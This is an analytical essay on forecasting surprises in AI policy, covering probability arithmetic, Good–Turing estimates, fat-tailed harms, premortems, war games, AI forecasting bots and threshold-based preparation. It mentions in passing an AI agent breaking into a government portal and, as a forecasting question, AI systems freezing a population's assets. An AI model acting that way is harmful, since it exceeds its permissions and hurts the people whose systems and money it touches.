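A forecaster can consider each surprise on a list unlikely and still expect at least one to happen. Suppose the list contains 20 independent events, each with a 5% chance of happening by 2036. The chance that none happens is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%. The probabilities in this example are invented.

Real events often share causes. If AI dramatically sped up its own research, a fall in office employment and a broken cipher would both become more likely. A forecaster can allow for this by estimating the probability of the most important shared cause, then giving each event one probability if the cause occurs and another if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by the chances that the cause does and doesn't occur, must equal the event's original probability.

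Suppose the speed-up has a 10% chance of happening. Each event has a 32% chance with the speed-up and a 2% chance without it, which averages out at 5%. The chance of at least one event is almost 100% with the speed-up and 33% without it. The overall chance is therefore 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 33%, or about 40%.

| | Independent events | One shared cause | All happen or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of events | 1 | 1 | 1 |
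| Chance of at least one | 64% | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 8% | 5% |

A shared cause makes it less likely that at least one event on the list will happen, but much more likely that several will happen together. The second effect may matter more to a government, because a plan that works for one shock can fail when five arrive at once. Events that rule one another out have the opposite effect. If no two of the 20 could both happen, their probabilities would add up to 100% and one of them would be certain to happen.

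The result depends heavily on the small probabilities that go into it, and few people can reliably tell a 2% event from a 5% one. With 20 independent events at 2% each, the chance of at least one happening is 33%. At 10% each, it is 88%.

The length of the list matters just as much. Fifty independent events, each with a 5% chance of happening, give a 92% chance of at least one, so anyone can make a surprise look almost certain by adding entries or splitting one event into several. Forecasters should settle on the list before calculating and leave out events that would hardly matter.

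### New kinds of event

A list of named events can't cover events nobody has thought of, but a record of past surprises contains some information about them. If almost every surprise so far was the first of its kind, the next one probably will be too.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to measure this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states the problem in terms of an urn. Someone draws coloured balls, putting each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will have a colour they haven't seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate is:

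chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen

To estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, a forecaster decides what counts as a surprise, collects every case from a fixed period, sorts the cases into kinds, and divides the number of kinds that occurred only once by the total number of cases. For example, if a record of 30 surprises included nine kinds that occurred only once, the estimate would be 9/30, or 30%.

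We can see why it works by treating each of the 30 events in turn as the last to happen. Nine were the only events of their kind, so each of those would have been new. The other 21 would not, because each shares its kind with at least one of the other 29 events. The last event would therefore have been new in nine cases out of 30.

The estimate is rough with so few events. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the method's average squared error is at most about 0.61 divided by the number of events. With 30 events, the typical error can be as large as about 14 percentage points, even when the method's assumptions hold.

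*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes an extension, the Good–Toulmin estimate, which predicts how many new kinds will appear as the record grows. Suppose that in the same record of 30 surprises, nine kinds occurred once, three occurred twice and five occurred three times. For the next ten surprises, a third as many as in the record, the estimate is 9 × (1/3) − 3 × (1/3)² + 5 × (1/3)³, or about 2.9 new kinds. The estimate becomes unreliable when it covers more future surprises than the record contains.

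The answer depends heavily on how the forecaster defines a kind:

| How the forecaster sorts the 30 events | Kinds | Kinds seen once | Chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| By field, such as science or politics | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| By what happened | 17 | 9 | 30% |
| Each event separately | 30 | 30 | 100% |

These definitions are all valid. Moltbook, for example, could count as a security failure, a short-lived craze or the first social network for AI agents. The most useful definition groups events that call for the same preparations, because a new kind of event is then one that existing plans don't cover. Forecasters need to choose the definition before counting, or they can pick whichever one gives the answer they want.

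The method also assumes that each event comes independently from the same unchanging set of possibilities. AI doesn't fit this assumption well. An agent couldn't break into a government portal before companies gave agents access to the internet, so no record from 2020 could have included such a case. If new abilities keep making new kinds of event possible, the estimate will be too low. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimate of the unseen share is reliable without some assumption about how the events arise.

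A forecaster can check whether the process has changed by making the estimate from the first 20 events and counting how many of the last ten were new. If the estimate was 30% and six of the ten were new, the process has probably changed, because a steady 30% chance would produce six or more only about one time in 20.

### The share to keep for "something else"

When a question has a list of possible answers, forecasters also have to choose a residual probability, the chance that none of those answers happens. The best evidence is how often similar lists failed in the past. If the lists for 2 of 18 old questions left out what happened, the failure rate is 11%. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, which gives (2 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 15%. The forecaster then multiplies the probability of each listed answer by 0.85 so that the listed answers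 and the residual add up to 100%. With no failures in 18 questions, the same correction would give 5% instead of zero.

If the forecaster's first guess was lower than the corrected rate, the rate is probably more reliable, because even the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment gave missing causes only half the weight they should have.

The share of probability reserved for unlisted outcomes doesn't need to be exact. Suppose these outcomes occur 5% of the time. Compared with reserving the correct 5%, reserving 10% raises a forecaster's average surprisal by only 0.02 bits per question, and reserving 1% raises it by 0.06 bits. Reserving nothing is much worse, because the surprisal is infinite if an unlisted outcome occurs.

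No formula can give the right share to leave for surprises, because old lists don't show how complete today's list is. Even if such lists failed 15% of the time, 18 in a row would succeed about one time in 20, so a clean record of that length rules out little. The share should also be smaller for a question about which company will have the best model next month than for the same question about 2036. We mostly can't use old questions to estimate how much smaller, because hardly anyone was asking such questions about AI ten years ago.

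In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call this problem "limited awareness", which means failing to consider every possibility that matters. They begin with the puzzle that people seem to learn which situations are likely to produce new possibilities, even though they can't control which possibilities they are unaware of and every new one surprises them.

That kind of learning is enough to set a residual probability, because the forecaster only needs to know whether similar lists usually turn out to be incomplete, not what is missing from them.

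The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that once a forecaster identifies a new possibility, the old ones should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Suppose a forecaster gives three companies chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of having the best model, then hears of a fourth and gives it 20%. Under this rule, the others fall to 40%, 24% and 16%. That makes sense if the newcomer threatens all three equally. But the rule fails if the newcomer has just hired most of the first company's researchers, because the first company's chance should then fall by a larger proportion than the others' chances.

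A residual probability also doesn't measure how much harm an unlisted outcome would do. A forecaster who reserves 10% for "something else" could be well calibrated even if one such outcome causes more damage than all the others combined.

### When rare events cause most of the harm

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, thinks yes-or-no forecasts are a poor guide whenever rare events do most of the damage. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but has bet on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast because the market will probably rise a little, but if it falls, it could fall a long way.

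The mathematics is simple for a harm of size *X* and a threshold *K*. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected harm from cases above the threshold as:

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

A yes-or-no forecast gives only the first term. The second term, which covers how far the harm goes beyond the threshold, is small when very large cases are extremely rare but can be larger than the first when they aren't.

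Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that a cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion of damage. In many fields, the chance of exceeding a large size *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^(−α), and the average harm from events above a threshold is then α/(α − 1) times the threshold. If α is 3, the average is $1.5 billion and the expected harm is $15 million. If α is 1.15, a value Taleb uses in one illustration, the average is $7.7 billion and the expected harm is $77 million, although the 1% forecast is correct in both cases.

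If α is 1 or less, the average in the formula is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put pandemics and wars in this range. The number of people alive limits the real average, but it still depends mostly on the worst cases, which are too rare to measure well.

An earlier paper, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), used Covid-19 to make a similar case and called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) replied that the programme had never claimed to measure extreme risks. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

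Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precautions depend on probabilities, even if nobody states them. Society can't guard against every imaginable disaster, so people have to decide which ones are too unlikely to act on. Better forecasters make fewer mistakes when deciding this. In an illustration based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats raise false alarms in 50% of cases where there is no threat, compared with 67% for ordinary forecasters. Policymakers then have to decide how many false alarms they will accept.

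Taleb and colleagues were not persuaded, and ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever change a decision. Tetlock and colleagues had given a stronger example, in which early warnings in the autumn of 2019 raise a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A change that large would justify buying masks and vaccines early, even if nobody knew how many people would die.

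Taleb and Tetlock, the leading figures on the two sides, disagree about a paper they wrote together, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). Tetlock takes it to mean that the two approaches are complementary, while Taleb takes it to mean that they are not complementary for variables with extreme outcomes.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. We therefore can't yet use short-term records to decide whose estimates of extreme risk to trust.

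Tetlock is right that people can't choose precautions without some judgment of probability, but Taleb's objection applies to many questions about AI, including how much damage a cyberattack or a financial crash would do. It matters much less for questions such as whether a law will pass or a model will reach a certain score. For open-ended harms, forecasters should ask about several thresholds. If they give a 10% chance of losses above $10 billion and a 2% chance of losses above $100 billion, losses ten times as large are only five times as rare. If that pattern continued, each tenfold step up in size would add twice as much expected harm as the one before. Forecasters who asked only about $10 billion would miss this. Even with several thresholds, they still have to assume how quickly the probabilities fall beyond the highest one.

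## Whether particular surprises can be found in advance

A government that knows roughly how much surprise to expect still doesn't know which events to prepare for. Planners have several methods for thinking of possibilities they have overlooked, and most produce longer lists. There is much less evidence that the added possibilities include the events that matter.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

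In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were set in either the past or the future and described as either certain or possible. People gave more reasons for the certain events, and more of those reasons were specific incidents. Whether an event was in the past or the future made little difference.

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions at work, drew on this research for a method he calls the premortem. A project leader asks the team to imagine that their plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason each until every reason has been read, and the leader uses the full list to improve the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise the boss's plan in a meeting can show their skill by explaining how it failed.

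Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 experiments he cited don't support that claim, because they measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

In 2010 Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem on 178 students, who assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons. This was probably an improvement, since most people start out overconfident, but no epidemic tested the plan, so we don't know whether their new worries were the right ones.

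Looking for more reasons can also backfire. In a 2002 experiment, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten thought the real outcome had been more inevitable, apparently because they found the task hard. Likewise, a team that struggles to imagine failures may decide that failure is unlikely. If failures are easy to imagine, the team may instead overrate the risk, because naming reasons for an outcome makes it seem more likely.

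Forecasters should therefore use premortems to find questions, and estimate the probabilities separately. The organisers of an AI survey could imagine that it is December 2031 and their questions have missed the three most important events of the past five years, then each write down what those events were. This would take an afternoon, and would be worthwhile even if it produced only one good new question.

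### Scenarios and war games

Scenario planners usually choose the two uncertainties that matter most to them and combine two possible outcomes of each into four futures. They write a history of how each future came about, then check how their current plans would work in it. For AI, the two uncertainties could be how fast its abilities improve and how fast the economy adopts it. Sarma and colleagues note that some people worry most about fast improvement with slow adoption, because outsiders would see little of the progress until companies decided to release it.

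Working through scenarios doesn't reliably make people less confident. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published three field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments before and after working with several scenarios. The experts were about as confident afterward as before, but they preferred more flexible investments. In the tournaments that identified the superforecasters, training in probability improved accuracy more than training in scenarios did.

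A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The average answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though a break could also happen without an invasion.

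A scenario with eight steps, each 85% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a 27% chance of coming true in full. Readers who find every step convincing may give the whole scenario a probability closer to 85%. Planners can reduce this error by estimating the probability of the broad outcome before anyone reads the scenario.

In war games, players take the roles of governments or companies and respond to one another's moves, while umpires decide what happens. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran such games, argued that nobody can make a list of the things that would never occur to them. An opponent who is trying to win may think of some of those things.

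The best evidence for role-playing comes from Kesten Green's 2002 study of six real conflicts. Students who only read about a conflict predicted the decision correctly 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When students acted out the roles, they reached the real decision 64% of the time. But Green gave participants a list of possible decisions, so the study shows that role-playing helps people choose among listed outcomes, not that it helps them think of unlisted ones.

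Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that American naval officers had played out the war with Japan so often in war games that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Hindsight may have led him to overstate how much the games anticipated, but the officers still failed to foresee a tactic that killed thousands of sailors.

Players' conclusions also depend on the assumptions organisers give them. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants in 2024 war games about advanced AI recommended very different policies depending on how they defined human-level AI and how much warning they expected.

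In a 2026 RAND review of forecasting and scenarios, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts mainly to decide which scenarios to plan for. Planners should look for futures that are plausible, would have large consequences and have received too little preparation. Defence planners already treat a crisis over Taiwan this way, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

This is sensible advice, but the review also shows how a list of futures can become too narrow. It mostly assumes that AI investment and progress will continue, and although it calls a stall plausible, it doesn't develop a scenario for one. Language models also drafted most of its text. The researchers checked the drafts and found no consistent bias, but acknowledged that several models might share blind spots.

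### Searching for weak signals

In 2009 and 2010 a committee of American experts worked on a system that would search for new threats indefinitely, unlike a scenario workshop, which ends after a few days. Two defence offices had asked for advice because they feared that an enemy could turn an ordinary commercial technology into a weapon.

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes how a system for forecasting these technologies would work. Its operators would collect ideas from experts and the public, rank technologies by their likely impact and how soon they might arrive, and choose signs to watch for each one. They would keep every old forecast to check and improve their methods. The committee wanted contributors from many countries, including young researchers, whom forecasters tend to overlook in favour of established experts.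 It was especially interested in rarely mentioned technologies, since existing systems probably already track the popular ones.

The National Research Council committee proposed in a second report that the system also store the questions people ask it. A car designer might watch the price of batteries to see when electric cars become practical, while an engineer watches it for its effect on the power grid. If people in unrelated fields start asking about the same thing, their interest may itself be a signal. This is one of the few proposals aimed directly at questions forecasters have not thought to ask.

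The committee's task was to outline a system, and there is no clear public record that the Defense Department built all of it. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, paid for narrower projects in the following years. One, FUSE, searched scientific papers and patents for emerging fields, and another, SciCast, asked the public to forecast developments in science. Both have ended. *Popular Science* magazine's prediction market, which the committee cited as an example, attracted more than 37,000 users but closed in May 2009. A permanent system needs continued funding, even in years when it finds nothing.

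False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a system monitors 10,000 obscure technologies, ten of which will matter. If it flags 80% of those ten and 5% of the rest, it will produce about 508 warnings, of which eight are right. Language models could now do the first round of checking cheaply, but someone would still have to decide which of the remaining warnings to spend money on.

### Early signs of one surprise

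Once someone has named a possible surprise, forecasters can use a conditional tree to find early signs of it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the interviews into 75 questions, then asked eight superforecasters how much the answer to each question would change their minds about that risk.

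Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. They also focused more on harm caused by AI, which made up 20% of the interview questions but only 7% of the platforms' questions. One of the highest-rated questions was whether AI systems would do things like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

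The factor of nine is very uncertain because there were only eight raters. But the interviews did produce questions that large forecasting sites had neglected, which is better evidence than most of these methods have.

A sudden fall in office employment can show how a list of early signs works. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that, before the end of 2031, the number of American office jobs will fall by a fifth within two years. The probabilities in the table are invented.

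| Sign, by the end of 2028 | Chance if the fall is coming | Chance if it isn't | Forecast if the sign appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies with AI agents finish 30% more planned work | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Office hiring falls much further at companies that use AI heavily | 80% | 15% | 14% | 0.7% |
| A large supplier sells AI that replaces whole departments and pays for its mistakes | 60% | 10% | 16% | 1.4% |

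No single sign makes the fall likely. If all three appeared and were otherwise unrelated, the forecast would rise to 78%. But they could all result from the same improvement in AI's reliability. If they nearly always appeared together, seeing all three would mean little more than seeing one, and the forecast should stay near 15%. The forecaster therefore has to estimate, before the signs appear, how closely they are related.

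An official also needs to know what might prevent or soften the fall. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how high unemployment among office workers will be in 2031 if Congress funds wage insurance by 2028, and how high if it doesn't.

These conditional forecasts can mislead, because Congress would be more likely to fund wage insurance if office workers were already losing their jobs. Unemployment might then be higher with the insurance than without it, even if the insurance helped. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that forecasters can reduce this problem by adding more conditions, such as the state of the economy when the law passes. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which are too many for people to forecast but manageable for a machine.

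### Can AI forecasters ask the missing questions?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that someone else has written. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

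| Period | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. Even a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, a bot that combined a Google model with a news search had come 37th of 551, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports. That bot was simpler than the systems start-ups now build, so the comparison exaggerates how much the underlying models improved. In July, the Forecasting Research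 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found that AI probably matched top human forecasters on a different set of questions.

These systems succeed largely by doing more research than a person has time for. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster warns that such systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Missed connections may matter more when the task is to think of new questions, because nobody has told the system what to look up.

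The record on set questions may not carry over to harder ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. To test this further, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can go back, change one decision and see what happens. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September, an outcome with a surprisal of 4.3 bits.

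Researchers have used language models to build systems that write forecasting questions in large numbers and later settle them automatically. They judge these systems mainly on whether the questions are clear and the answers are correct, so a system could score perfectly without producing a question about anything like Moltbook.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Start-ups already train forecasting systems by giving them only information from before a certain date. Researchers could give a system nothing later than December 2024, ask it for the 100 most important questions about 2025, and compare these with 100 questions that human forecasters wrote at that time. Independent judges would list the 20 most important AI events of 2025 before seeing either set of questions, then count how many of the events each set covered.

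The judges would need strict rules about how closely a question must match an event. They would also need several years of events, because if the AI's questions covered 12 of the 20 events and the people's covered eight, the difference could easily be luck. Until someone runs such a test, good results in the Metaculus Cup are weak evidence that AI can find the questions people miss.

### Preparing without a prediction

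Governments and companies can prepare for a surprise without knowing whether it will happen, by deciding in advance to act when a measurement passes a threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research.

Such plans still depend on a forecast of how fast the measurement will rise. Suppose a government needs 18 months to recruit and train AI inspectors, and wants them ready by the time AI can complete a 160-hour software project. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, the government can start recruiting when the horizon reaches 27 hours. If it doubles every four months, the government has to start at seven hours. If the government expected the slower pace and started at 27 hours, but the horizon grew at the faster pace, the inspectors would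 be ready almost eight months late.

AI can also pass a threshold without anyone acting. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires" because AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that people expected to last for years, with little change in policy. People argue about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners can't foresee. Sarma and colleagues would rather use measurements to guide regular reviews. But a review can easily lead only to another review, so governments should probably make small, reversible steps automatic and leave the expensive ones for discussion.

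The right measurement also depends on the danger. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security rules should be based on what unreleased models can do. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but only if the system for paying it is already in place, and setting that up can take years of legislation.

The alternative is to choose a plan that works reasonably well in many futures. The table gives invented costs, in billions of dollars, for three ways of preparing.

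| Choice | AI stalls | AI improves steadily | AI improves very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Build a small capacity that can grow | 8 | 10 | 45 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Whichever future arrives, building a small capacity is at most $15 billion worse than the best choice for that future, while preparing fully can be $30 billion worse and waiting can be $70 billion worse. If a stall and steady progress are equally likely, the small capacity has the lowest expected cost unless very fast progress is more than about 58% likely. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 50% could therefore both choose the small capacity.

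Under this approach, the country pays for capacity it may not need, and still has too little if AI improves very fast. Overreacting also does harm, some of it hard to see. Sarma and colleagues note that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and that nobody can count the inventions never attempted. Planners who consider only the worst case can justify almost any amount of spending.

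A choice that works in three futures may fail in a fourth that nobody put in the table. Skilled staff, spare money and the authority to act quickly help with more kinds of events than equipment built for one threat. These also take time to build, and many of them would not be ready if the shortest forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise starting now, with the preparations that can be finished soonest.
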